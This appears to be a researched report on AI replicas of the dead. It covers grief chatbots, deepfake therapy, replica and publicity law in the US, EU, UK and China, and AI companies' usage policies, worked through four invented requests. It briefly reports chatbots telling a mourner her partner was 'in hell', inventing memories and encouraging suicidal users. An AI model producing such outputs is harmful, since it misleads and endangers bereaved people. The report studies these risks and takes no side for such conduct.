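The fullest account of one mourner's experience is Jason Fagone's 2021 story for the San Francisco Chronicle, which Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints with his notes. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, lost his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to a rare liver disease in December 2012, when she was 23. He was visiting friends when her condition suddenly worsened, and doctors had put her on life support by the time he reached the hospital. Eight years later he had anxiety and depression, lived in a basement flat and rarely spoke to anyone.

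In September 2020 he paid $5 for an account on Project December. He gave the site some of Jessica's old text messages and an introductory paragraph, and the language model GPT-3 wrote replies in her style. This was only text chat, not a replica. He typed through most of the night, broke down in tears, and fell asleep beside the computer.

The chatbot made many mistakes. Nieman Storyboard reproduces two exchanges, one in which the chatbot called Jessica's sister "our daughter" and one in which it invented childhood nicknames for her. Barbeau was patient with these errors because the real Jessica had also been confused near the end of her illness.

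The site's creator, Jason Rohrer, had given every chatbot a limited life to control his costs. Barbeau used up 45 per cent of the Jessica chatbot's life on the first night. He didn't want to watch her "die", so he rationed what was left, returning briefly on her birthday and after an argument with friends. By March 2021 a third remained, and on most days he didn't need it. He felt calmer and less guilty about surviving her, and he partly credited the chatbot.

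He may be right, but Fagone also interviewed him 10 or 12 times during those months, often going through the chats line by line and asking about Jessica. Long conversations with a sympathetic listener could have helped an isolated man as much as the software did. The chatbot's limited life probably mattered too, and a company that charges by the month has no reason to copy that limit.

Jessica's family gave him permission to talk to the reporter about her. Her mother was glad if the chats comforted him but avoided reading them. Her sister Amanda asked whether he would have to grieve again if the AI became unavailable. OpenAI later cut off the site's access to GPT-3 for a time.

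### What other users report

For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a simulation of a dead person for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant, so companies that don't sell grief products are already involved.

Most of the 26 users said the simulations brought relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Another user called hers "a crutch" that could hold her up for a moment.

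The same woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten the incident or the software had made it up. Another participant said she would gradually forget how stern her father had been because she didn't want him to be like that. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion". The daughter in Request D is safer because she is writing the message herself. If she asks an assistant to improve her draft, the assistant shouldn't add incidents she didn't mention.

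Li and Lan recruited through social media and accepted only people with at least a month's use, so their sample excludes anyone who found the experience horrible and quit within the month. They also had no comparison group.

Manning and colleagues had 16 participants spend about 20 minutes with each of two chatbots. One wrote as the dead person, and the other described that person from the outside, like a family archivist. Most participants found the first more vivid. One participant said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad", while another preferred the archivist because the first was "almost too real". Several people started calling even the archivist "grandma" or "grandpa", so a provider that allowed only the archivist might not keep users at a safe distance.

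Participants worried about dependence, though mostly for other people. A single session can't show whether they were right. Fourteen of the 16 had lost the person at least a year before, so the study provides little evidence about the first months of grief, when people may be most likely to ask for a replica.

### Therapists behind the face

In deepfake therapy, a clinician talks to the patient over video while software replaces the clinician's face with someone else's. In the first study, *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022), the face belonged to a man who had committed sexual violence against the patient. Two women with post-traumatic stress disorder each had one 90-minute session, which they could stop at any time. A clinical psychologist answered as the perpetrator in an undisguised voice. Both women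 reported benefits, but they wanted to confront an attacker, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to bereaved people who want a loved one back.

There is even less evidence on deepfake therapy for grief. BMJ's *Is deepfake therapy ethically and legally acceptable?* (2024) found no evidence yet that it works. It traces the first attempt with bereaved people to a 2020 Dutch documentary, in which trained therapists voiced the dead. An abstract reposted by Behaviorist Book Club describes a study that combines deepfakes with imagery rescripting, a treatment in which patients rework distressing memories of the loss. The study has nine participants, and the abstract gives no results. Participants start treatment at different times so that researchers can check whether each one improves only after starting, which is called a multiple baseline design. According to the abstract, the standard treatment,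 cognitive behavioural therapy, has only small to moderate effects, so researchers have good reason to look for something better.

No one seems to have published a randomised trial of replicas for grief. By contrast, *Emotion-focused therapy in the treatment of prolonged grief disorder* (Gamoneda, Caperos and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of a conventional therapy, which will randomly assign 128 adults to therapy or a self-help programme. Kloetstra (2024) studied willingness to use deepfakes in grief treatment among 136 bereaved Dutch adults and 91 clinicians, and *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports that most Canadians surveyed wouldn't turn to a griefbot after losing a partner. Neither survey shows how replicas affect the bereaved people who use them.

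### Objections and replies

Hatherley and colleagues, philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, think interactive simulations of the dead could one day have a place in grief therapy, though they don't want clinics to use them yet. They start from the *empty chair* exercise, in which a patient speaks to the dead person as if he were in the room, then changes places and answers for him. Studies have found that this eases complicated grief. A simulation might make the exercise more vivid.

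Using a chatbot would also change who answers. In the empty chair exercise, the patient works out for herself what her father would say, and that may be what helps. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the software's replies could have different effects. Request D is closer to the empty chair than a chatbot is in this respect, because the daughter has to decide what her father says.

Critics say that simulations of the dead interfere with natural grieving. Defenders reply that antidepressants do too, and that what matters is whether a treatment works. That is fair, but antidepressants went through trials first. Defenders respond similarly to concerns about addiction, pointing out that doctors prescribe addictive drugs under regulation, but mourners who use chatbots have no prescriber.

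Their reply on deception is better. Users generally know they are taking part in a kind of theatre, and it is patronising to assume that grief makes people unable to tell fiction from reality. An exercise that felt completely fake wouldn't help anyone. They admit that users can lose sight of the pretence. While Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her dead father, she learned that her mother was dying, and she half hoped that if the chatbot worked she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

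Another objection is that a therapist with a deepfaked face could do the same job more safely. Hatherley and colleagues answer that patients benefit from building the simulation themselves, and that a model trained on someone's messages can sound more like that person than a therapist can. Both may be true, but a therapist is much less likely to tell a patient that her dead partner is "in hell", as one chatbot told Christi Angel, a practising Christian.

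They also defend simulations that depart from the truth. A therapist helping a patient forgive her abusive father, for example, might leave out his hostile language, much as an actor takes liberties with a historical figure. This seems acceptable in private therapy, provided that the patient knows about the change and wants it. The comparison with acting is imperfect, though, because a theatregoer can look up the real figure afterwards, while the patient's memory may be the main record of her father, and the softened version could alter that memory. She might also forgive him because of an apology he never made. If the daughter in Request D asks for a gentler father than the one she had, an assistant can reasonably write one, but it shouldn't tell her that he really felt this way.

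### One message or a companion

A scripted message avoids several of these dangers. The daughter knows every word in advance, so the voice can't tell her that her father is in hell or invent a scarf. It also can't keep her talking. She could still play it fifty times a day, as she could a real voicemail, but she would hear nothing new to draw her back. And because she has the file, she won't suffer a second loss if a company shuts down its service.

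She gives up the chance to be surprised in return, because she wrote the script herself. Barbeau valued being surprised and said he "never imagined that she would have things to say to me."

These arguments rest on how the two things work, because nobody appears to have compared their effects on mourners. Pizzoli and colleagues found no research even on people listening to recordings of the dead, only online posts in which some people found old voicemails comforting and others found them too painful. Not all experts consider scripts low-risk. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* (2026) considers a therapist who uses a dead relative's likeness to deliver scripted goodbyes over a limited period. It rates the remaining risk as moderate to high and would allow the practice only in research or specialist settings. The rating is a judgement about video for patients, not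 a measurement, but it is a reason not to call the daughter's message safe.

Supervision by a therapist affects the risks of a replica more than the software does. Therapists can screen out people with severe traumatic stress, delusions, or religious beliefs that rule out a purely symbolic conversation, as they already do for exercises like the empty chair. Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* explains that therapist and client can also return to an ordinary video call at any point in a session. A commercial service has neither safeguard by default, and it earns more when customers can't stop using the replica. Spitale and Germani imagine a firm that makes an avatar of a grandfather without being asked, then offers it to his family for $9.99 a month.

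A general-purpose assistant also works outside a clinical setting and offers no follow-up appointments. It can at least make one file and stop, without offering to create an interactive replica of the father that she can talk to every night.

### Signs in the conversation

Some warning signs may appear in what a requester writes, though each has an innocent reading.

| Concern | What she might write | What else it could mean |
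|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | She will be with her father soon | She is religious and expects to meet him eventually |
| A child is asking | She has to finish before school | She is a teacher |
| She believes he is present | He will tell her whether to sell the house, and she will obey | She is asking herself what he would have advised |
| A relative objects | Her brother begged her not to do this | The two have quarrelled for years |

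The most urgent risk is suicide. Scientific American reports that chatbots have encouraged suicidal people to carry out their plans, and the psychotherapist Nigel Mulligan has warned that a simulated parent might ask a mourner to join it in the afterlife. An assistant that sees any hint that a mourner is suicidal should stop playing the dead person and ask directly whether the mourner is safe.

Children need more care because, as Spitale and Germani note, a young child who talks with a simulated parent may insist that the parent is alive. The user may well be an adult who wants a message from a dead mother for a six-year-old, so the assistant has to consider the child who will hear it as well as the user.

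Feeling the father's presence isn't a warning sign by itself. The University of Adelaide's *Breakthrough study reveals promising therapy for prolonged grief* states that 30 to 80 per cent of people report such experiences. It is more worrying if the daughter treats the software's sentences as his instructions.

A brother's objection doesn't show that the message would harm the daughter, but it is a good reason to make sure he never hears it by accident. Private replicas do reach other people. *Chinese man deepfakes late father to save grandma from grief* describes a man who used his dead father's likeness to keep his grandmother from learning of the death. His request might have looked much like the daughter's, but his listener was the one person who didn't know the father had died. Surprising someone with a replica is risky even when they know it is one. According to The Conversation, Kim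 Kardashian reportedly reacted with joy when her husband gave her a hologram of her dead father, but a daughter whose father had beaten her might not.

An assistant can't diagnose prolonged grief from one request. It lacks much of the information a clinician would want, such as whether the daughter has stopped meeting friends or how she looks when the recording ends. A service that remembers earlier conversations might notice if she returns every day for a new message, but she can use another service.

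### The cost of refusing

Refusal can also hurt the bereaved. One woman Li and Lan interviewed had told a friend she missed her grandfather, and the friend replied that what's done is done. An assistant that declines Request D with a short lecture on healthy grieving would sound much like that friend. The person making the request may also turn to a subscription service that asks no questions.

No study seems to have followed mourners whom an assistant turned away, so the size of this harm is unknown. It is probably small if the assistant offers something else, such as cleaning up the real voicemails, which contain things her father did say, or helping her write to him. A website called Living Memory Home guides bereaved people through writing and imagined dialogue without copying anyone's voice. *Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs (LMH-4-DCP)* reports that in a pilot with 100 people,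 symptoms of prolonged grief fell over one week of use. A week is short, and some of them might have improved anyway, but there is even less evidence for the cloned voice.

Withdrawing an interactive replica after someone has started using it is likely to be worse than declining to provide it. A daughter who is refused a replica of her father may be disappointed, but if she has spoken to it every evening for six months, she may feel that he has died again when it is shut down. Providers shouldn't offer these replicas unless they are prepared to keep them running or help users stop gradually.

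## What does the law allow?

The daughter in Request D can probably make a message in her dead father's voice without breaking any law on replicas. Most of these laws apply only when someone publishes the replica, and several protect only famous people. The police, the museum and the charity all want to show their replicas to the public, so they have more laws to check. Whether those laws allow it will depend on where they are and sometimes on how the subject earned a living.

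### California and New York

In the United States, the *right of publicity* lets people control the commercial use of their likeness. Each state decides whether to recognize this right and whether it continues after death. Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that some states have no such right. California and New York have passed specific rules on replicas of the dead.

California had long let heirs control a famous person's likeness in advertising and merchandise, but it exempted films, plays and other "expressive works", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836*. The bill of that name took effect in January 2025 and removed part of the exemption. Under the amended statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, anyone who produces or distributes a replica of a "deceased personality" in an expressive film or sound recording without permission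 owes the right holder at least $10,000. Protection lasts for 70 years after death and covers people who died before the law existed.

A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or because they died. The painter in Request B probably qualifies. The murdered teenager in A and the child in C probably don't, although a notorious killing can give a victim's likeness commercial value. The person must also have had a permanent home in California when they died, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which represents advertisers in talks with performers' unions.

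If the subject left no will or contract covering the right, it passes to the spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are none. People who together hold more than half of the right must agree to any use. Suppose the father in Request D had been a famous singer and a widower with two children. The daughter and her brother would each hold exactly half, so she couldn't authorise a recording without his agreement. Even a private recording might need authorisation, because the statute covers producing a replica as well as distributing it.

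California law makes exceptions for news, criticism, scholarship and satire. It also allows documentary, historical and biographical portrayals with some fictional content, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds. Request B probably fits this exception, and the museum's wall panel makes that more likely. The museum also has the estate's agreement. Heirs can't recover damages for anything that happened before they registered, so the museum can check a public register to see who claims the painter's rights. But a registration records only what the claimant swore to, so it doesn't settle a family dispute.

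New York used to let producers use a replica of a dead person without the heirs' consent if a conspicuous notice in the credits stated that the heirs had not authorised it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) removed this defence, along with the requirement that the replica be likely to deceive the public about permission. The law firm MSK's *New York State Legislature’s Preliminary Response to AI* (2025) dates the change to 11 December 2025.

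But the New York rule covers few people. The current text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, restricts replicas only of dead performers, defined as people who lived in the state and regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Protection ends 40 years after death, and the law exempts works in which performers appear as themselves, except in live music. Ochoa's *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* adds that the original law covered only people who died on or after 29 May 2021.

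New York's replica law excludes Greta Garbo, who died in the state in 1990 after living there for decades. If New York was her permanent home, California's law doesn't protect her either. SKF, the ball-bearing company, may therefore have sought her family's agreement when neither law required it.

Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but MSK explains that the term covers only invented people who are not recognisable as any real performer. An advertiser who recreates a dead film star therefore has no duty to disclose it under that law.

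### A federal bill for everyone

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone, famous or not, the right to control public uses of their replica. After death, the right would pass to heirs like other property, so the parents of the teenager in Request A would normally hold it. Permission would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A court would also have to approve permission for a living child's replica, but the heir's signature would be enough for a dead child's.

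The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, but only if they showed that they had recently authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. This suits a film star's estate much better than a bereaved family. Parents who kept a murdered child's face out of public view for those ten years would lose control of it. Sedar Soares had been dead for 19 years when the Rotterdam police released their film.

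The painter's estate would face a similar test. Because he died more than ten years ago, it would have to register within 90 days after the law took effect and show that someone had used his likeness publicly, with permission, in the two years before Congress passed the law.

The bill exempts news, documentaries, scholarship and satire, with conditions. It also exempts accredited non-profit schools acting without a commercial purpose, and non-profit libraries and archives that meet several tests. None of these exemptions mentions museums or police. Request B might fit the exemption for historical portrayals, but the police film in Request A would need the parents' permission or a broad reading of "public affairs".

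A software supplier would be liable if it had designed or marketed its product mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. The supplier of a general-purpose assistant probably wouldn't be liable on that ground. But anyone who publishes a replica could be liable if they know that the right holder hasn't agreed, or deliberately avoid finding out.

Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by a procedure that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he argued that the bill might apply to satire, although he had voted for it in committee. The bill has broad support, but a requester in December 2026 can't treat it as law.

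### Europe and the United Kingdom

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to the personal data of the dead. It lets each member country make its own rules, and Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. The regulation still protects living people who appear in the source material. If the charity in Request C uploads a home video of the dead child, the brother sitting beside her in the video has rights over his own data.

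National laws on portraits fill part of the gap. Under the Dutch Copyright Act, a dead person's parents, partner or children can oppose the publication of a portrait if they have a reasonable interest. The Rotterdam police therefore had a legal reason as well as a moral one to ask Sedar's parents for permission. The rule covers pictures, so it offers little help against a cloned voice.

The Danish government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its bill would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice, and this protection would last for 50 years after death. It would cover ordinary people as well as performers, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but a Danish museum would need to check what parliament has adopted before relying on that date.

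The United Kingdom has no general right over one's likeness. Its data protection law covers only the living, and nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, but an estate can use copyright in photographs and recordings, or object to an advertisement that falsely suggests its endorsement. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reports that actors signed an open letter in November 2026 asking for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes. Such rights would matter for the four requests only if they continued after death.

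### Relatives' claims in China

China gives ordinary families more protection than California does. Under Article 994 of its Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children or parents can sue someone who harms the person's likeness, reputation or privacy. If none of them is alive, other close relatives can sue. The dead person need not have been famous, and the code doesn't limit the protection to a fixed number of years. Another article forbids infringing someone's likeness by forging it with information technology, and the code protects voices in a similar way.

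Shi and DiFranzo describe how the father of the singer Qiao Renliang objected to synthetic videos of his son. He therefore had a legal basis for his objection. But this protection depends on relatives being willing to sue, and if they commissioned the replica themselves, there may be nobody left to object.

China also regulates the software. Since January 2023, services that edit faces or voices have had to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The rule has no provision for consent on behalf of someone who has died. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible or audible labels as well as hidden ones in the file's data. A provider can supply a copy without the visible or audible label if a user asks for one, but it must explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a record for at least six months.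 The daughter in Request D could ask for such a copy to avoid hearing an announcement before her father speaks.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides labeling duties between the company that builds a system and the *deployer*, the person or body that uses it.

Companies that build systems for talking to people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For Request B, visitors must therefore know the painter's answers come from a machine. Companies whose systems generate sound, pictures, video or text must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect, as far as technically feasible.

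A deployer who makes a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial by the time someone first sees or hears it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so the daughter in Request D needn't label her message, though the provider must still mark the file.

Request A may not involve a deepfake as the Act defines one, but that uncertainty isn't a good reason to leave out the label. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles "existing persons", objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A lawyer could argue that a dead boy is not an existing person, or that nobody would take his appeal about his own murder for real footage. But viewers who haven't heard of the murder could easily take the video for real, and a narrow reading of "existing" would mean the Act didn't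 cover fake recordings of any dead politician.

The Act relaxes the duty for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The maker must still disclose that the work contains generated material, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the display. A museum might argue that a notice across the painter's face would spoil the display, and use a panel beside the screen instead. This argument is weaker if the museum presents the portrait as a source of facts about his life, since visitors may not see it as fiction.

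The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply where the law authorises the use "to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute" crime. A police force that made a film in response to a crime would still need a separate law authorising the use. Even then, the exception would remove only the duty to label the film, and wouldn't replace the parents' consent or make an invented accusation fair.

A different rule applies if the police publish only a script that the assistant wrote. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Detectives who approve the script would normally meet that condition, but they would still have to label the video made from it.

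Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, except that generative AI systems already on the market were given more time to add machine-readable marks. The European Commission proposed this delay in November 2025, and lawmakers appear to have settled on a deadline of 2 December 2026, so older systems should now comply too. The delay did not cover deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a larger company, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

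### Lies told to suspects

Police can use the tools that make a convincing appeal to make convincing evidence too. American courts give police considerable freedom to lie during questioning. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), officers falsely told a murder suspect that his cousin had confessed. The US Supreme Court allowed the suspect's resulting confession because it was voluntary given all the circumstances.

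*State v. Cayward*, a 1989 Florida appeal court decision, set a limit on police use of fabricated evidence. Police suspected a 19-year-old man of sexually assaulting and killing his five-year-old niece. With the prosecutors' knowledge, they typed two false laboratory reports, one on a state agency's stationery and the other on a private testing company's. Both linked semen on the girl's underwear to him. Officers showed him the reports, and he later confessed. The trial judge excluded the confession, and the appeal court upheld that ruling.

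The judges thought a false document was different from a lie an officer tells aloud because a document can last indefinitely and looks authentic to people who don't know it is fake. A clerk might file it with the real evidence, a reporter might obtain it, or a court might later rely on it. The judges also worried that the public would stop trusting genuine official documents.

Each of these reasons applies at least as strongly to a fabricated voice or video. In *State v. Patton* (2003), an officer had pretended on tape to be an eyewitness to a murder. The suspect confessed after hearing the tape, and prosecutors later played it at his trial. A New Jersey appeals court held that this use of fabricated evidence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

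Nevada's Supreme Court disagreed in *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996). It held that a confession need not be excluded just because police had shown the suspect a false laboratory report, and considered whether the trick was likely to produce a false confession. That test is reasonable, but it addresses only part of the problem in *Cayward*, because a false report can mislead other people even if the confession is true.

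A labelled appeal like Request A is not a trick of this kind. The police would come much closer to one if they removed the label and played the film to a suspect, or had the teenager say he saw who shot him. Detectives can't know what he saw, and a viewer may mistake the line for evidence. In *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona case about Christopher Pelkey's replica, even an openly labelled video made the sentencing unfair. A request for a fake doorbell video that places a suspect at the scene is a clearer example of such a trick. Some American courts might admit a confession obtained with the video, but that doesn't make it safe to create.

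### The four requests in three places

The table applies when the subject lived in the place named and the requester will use the replica there. It covers replica rights and labels, but not copyright in the source material or every claim a family might bring.

| Request | California | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Police appeal | The replica statute probably doesn't protect an unknown teenager. | His parents can oppose publication. The police should label the film unless a law authorises an exception. | His parents can sue over harm to his likeness or reputation. The film needs a label. |
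| B. Painter's portrait | The estate's consent covers the use, and the biographical exception probably does too. | Surviving close relatives may object. Visitors must know that the portrait is artificial and that AI answers them. | Surviving close relatives may sue over harm. The portrait needs a label. |
| C. Charity film | The statute probably doesn't protect the child unless the death gave the child's likeness commercial value. | The parents can oppose publication. The charity must label the film. | The parents can sue over harm to the child's likeness or reputation. The film needs a label. |
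| D. Father's message | The statute doesn't apply unless the father's voice had commercial value. | The daughter needn't label it, but the provider must mark the file. | Other close relatives might object. She can ask for a copy without an audible label. |

Request C shows that lawful conduct can still be wrong. In California, a charity could probably invent speech for a dead child who was not publicly known, without telling the parents, and owe them nothing under the replica statute. The parents might have a claim over a photograph they took, but that would not make up for being unable to refuse.

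Famous families aren't always much better off. Rosenberg describes how users of OpenAI's video generator Sora made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. before the company let estates opt out. Some of those videos might have qualified as satire under California law, and people had already watched them by the time the estate could object.

The law offers the least guidance on private replicas and on what the dead person wanted. If the father in Request D had written in his diary that nobody should ever copy his voice, California's replica statute would give the diary no effect unless he was famous. In China, a relative could cite the diary in court, but the daughter who wants the recording is one of the few people entitled to object on his behalf.

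## What do AI companies' rules say?

The daughter in Request D, who wants a message in her dead father's voice, can break the AI company's rules without breaking the law. Companies publish two relevant kinds of rules. A *usage policy* binds customers, who can lose their accounts if they break it. A second document describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is the constitution by Askell and Carlsmith. Both companies train their models to follow these documents but admit that the models sometimes fall short.

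A model can follow its own rules even when the customer breaks the usage policy. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could ask the same question. If a thief does, OpenAI treats this as misuse by the human and may penalize the account. Similarly, an assistant might be right to help make a replica, even if the customer then breaches the usage policy by publishing it without a label.

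### Whose consent does OpenAI require?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ban applies only when both conditions are met, so a customer could argue that she doesn't need consent for a replica that couldn't confuse anyone. OpenAI doesn't define "confuse authenticity". A clear "AI-generated" label may be enough if the phrase means mistaking a replica for real footage, but probably not if it also covers believing that a murdered boy held the views in a detective's script.

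The phrase "their consent" is hard to apply to the dead. Read literally, it means only the subject can consent, and none of the subjects in the four invented requests did. That would permanently rule out any replica of them that could confuse people, whatever their families wanted. A looser reading, which lets relatives or an estate consent for them, seems more likely because OpenAI has let estates object to replicas, though that isn't quite the same as letting them give consent.

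OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter than its usage policies about uploaded pictures and video. Customers may not use them to reproduce anyone's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights", even if the result is labelled. The terms don't specify whose consent is needed, so a relative's might be enough.

The same condition applies to Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Customers must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their own users to do the same.

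The charity in Request C would therefore break OpenAI's terms if it uploaded the dead child's photo without permission, even if it labelled the film clearly. The museum in Request B has the estate's agreement, which is enough on the looser reading. A message the daughter wrote herself can't confuse her, so the usage policies hardly restrict her. If she also uploads her father's photo to make a video, she needs consent, and she may be the only person available to give it.

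The difference between the two documents leaves a gap for likenesses made without an uploaded picture. The makers of SKF's advertisement, for example, recreated Greta Garbo from written prompts. If a customer did this with OpenAI's tools, only the looser rule would clearly apply, although the audience would see the same face.

### Does a labelled police appeal count as impersonation?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* focuses more on deception than on consent. It forbids customers from impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction.

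The rule covers impersonation that is meant to mislead. In Request A, the police appeal, a force that tells viewers "Detectives wrote these words" is not attributing them to the boy. With only an "AI-generated" label, the force has a weaker case, since viewers may still think the words are his. If the film does break the rule, it needs the exception for parody, satire or fiction. It is neither parody nor satire, and it is hard to call fiction because the police want viewers to act on it.

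The impersonation rule doesn't mention consent. Anthropic separately forbids customers from violating privacy law or misusing private information, but privacy law often doesn't protect the dead. In California, the charity in Request C could perhaps comply with Anthropic's policy by labeling its film honestly, without ever contacting the parents. This is a serious weakness in the policy, because the main thing wrong with Request C is that the parents haven't given permission.

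Anthropic also requires any chatbot that deals with the public to disclose that it is AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A panel on a museum wall may not count as part of the interface, so the painter's portrait in Request B should tell each new visitor that it is AI.

The campaign *The Shotline* used recreated voices of shooting victims to call members of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic would treat it differently. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for lobbying, so it wouldn't allow the calls even with the families' consent. Anthropic forbids automated calls to officials at scale if they conceal that they are artificial. The message in the voice of Joaquin Oliver, one of the victims, disclosed that it was artificial, so that particular rule wouldn't prohibit the call.

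### Exceptions for institutions

OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any law enforcement use, including harmless ones, so the police in Request A would need approval even with a good label and the family's agreement. OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its other restrictions, based on who the partner is, what they want to do, what safeguards they have and what they promise. An exemption covers only the approved use. A museum or charity could in principle ask for one.

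Anthropic's list of forbidden police uses bars its models from suggesting whom to investigate, charge or sentence, and from helping to track people without their consent. Making a film that asks for witnesses involves none of this. But detectives would break the rule if they then asked the assistant to decide which of the people named in the tips to investigate.

Anthropic can also write contracts that adapt its restrictions for government customers, but it has no equivalent for charities or families. Its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers and safeguards, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. In a December 2025 copy of the page, the bans on disinformation campaigns and domestic surveillance still applied under these contracts.

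A company can check an institution's credentials much better than a model can during a conversation. But the problems with police and courtroom replicas have mostly come from particular scripts and images. The Amsterdam police were a real police force, but that doesn't settle whether they should have shown Bernadett Szabó in a leopard-print bra. Approving a force without reviewing the script would miss this kind of problem, so OpenAI would do better to approve each film than to approve the force once.

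### Dead celebrities on Sora

After releasing the video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, OpenAI quickly had to make rules about depicting the dead. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*, living public figures could opt out, but users were free to depict dead people. Users made videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. MPR News (2025) also mentions videos of the rapper Tupac Shakur and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers.

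Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and said they were "NOT what he'd want". Kelly Carlin-McCall, the daughter of the comedian George Carlin, said she received daily emails about such videos.

OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures. It said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likenesses, but didn't explain how recent a death had to be.

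That offer probably didn't cover Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* describes a user-made video of him making monkey noises during his "I have a dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King objected. In mid-October OpenAI paused the use of his likeness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). In a joint statement with King's estate, the company accepted that public figures and their families should have the final say over the use of their likenesses. Its opt-out offer to estates no longer included the word "recently". Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that OpenAI's wording left it free to allow King's likeness again once it had strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

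The free-speech argument has some merit. If heirs controlled every depiction, they could stop a historian or satirist from showing a famous person in a bad light. Bernice King answered that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". Both points can be right, because a history teacher's careful film of her father is very different from the monkey-noise video. Blocking his name stops both videos, while a rule based on content could separate them, but OpenAI would then have to decide which jokes about the dead are acceptable.

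An opt-out also has no effect until someone discovers the problem and complains. King had a well-known estate to object for him. PC Gamer quotes an objection that many dead people have no such representatives, which is true of nearly every murder victim. A victim's parents would have to learn that strangers were using the app to depict their child, and then persuade OpenAI that the child was a public figure.

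### After Sora

By March 2026 the rules were tighter. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says the company tried to block public figures unless they had registered their own likeness through a feature called characters. Anyone who registered could decide who used their likeness, see every video made with it and withdraw permission. People who uploaded photos of family or friends had to confirm that those people had consented, and stricter limits applied to photos of children.

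These rules didn't clearly cover the dead, who can't register. A daughter uploading a picture of her dead father couldn't truthfully confirm that he had consented, unless he had done so before he died. OpenAI didn't say whether her own consent would be enough.

The Sora app closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's service terms from November still mention it, but neither those terms nor the company's usage policies mention estates. In Sora's first weeks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would test approaches in Sora and then apply them across its products. A family that opted out in 2025 can't tell from the current rules whether its request applies to OpenAI's other tools.

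### Google and ElevenLabs

Google's rules for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbid impersonating a person, living or dead, in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The police and the museum could both comply by labelling their replicas clearly, but so could the charity, because this rule, like Anthropic's, doesn't require the family's consent.

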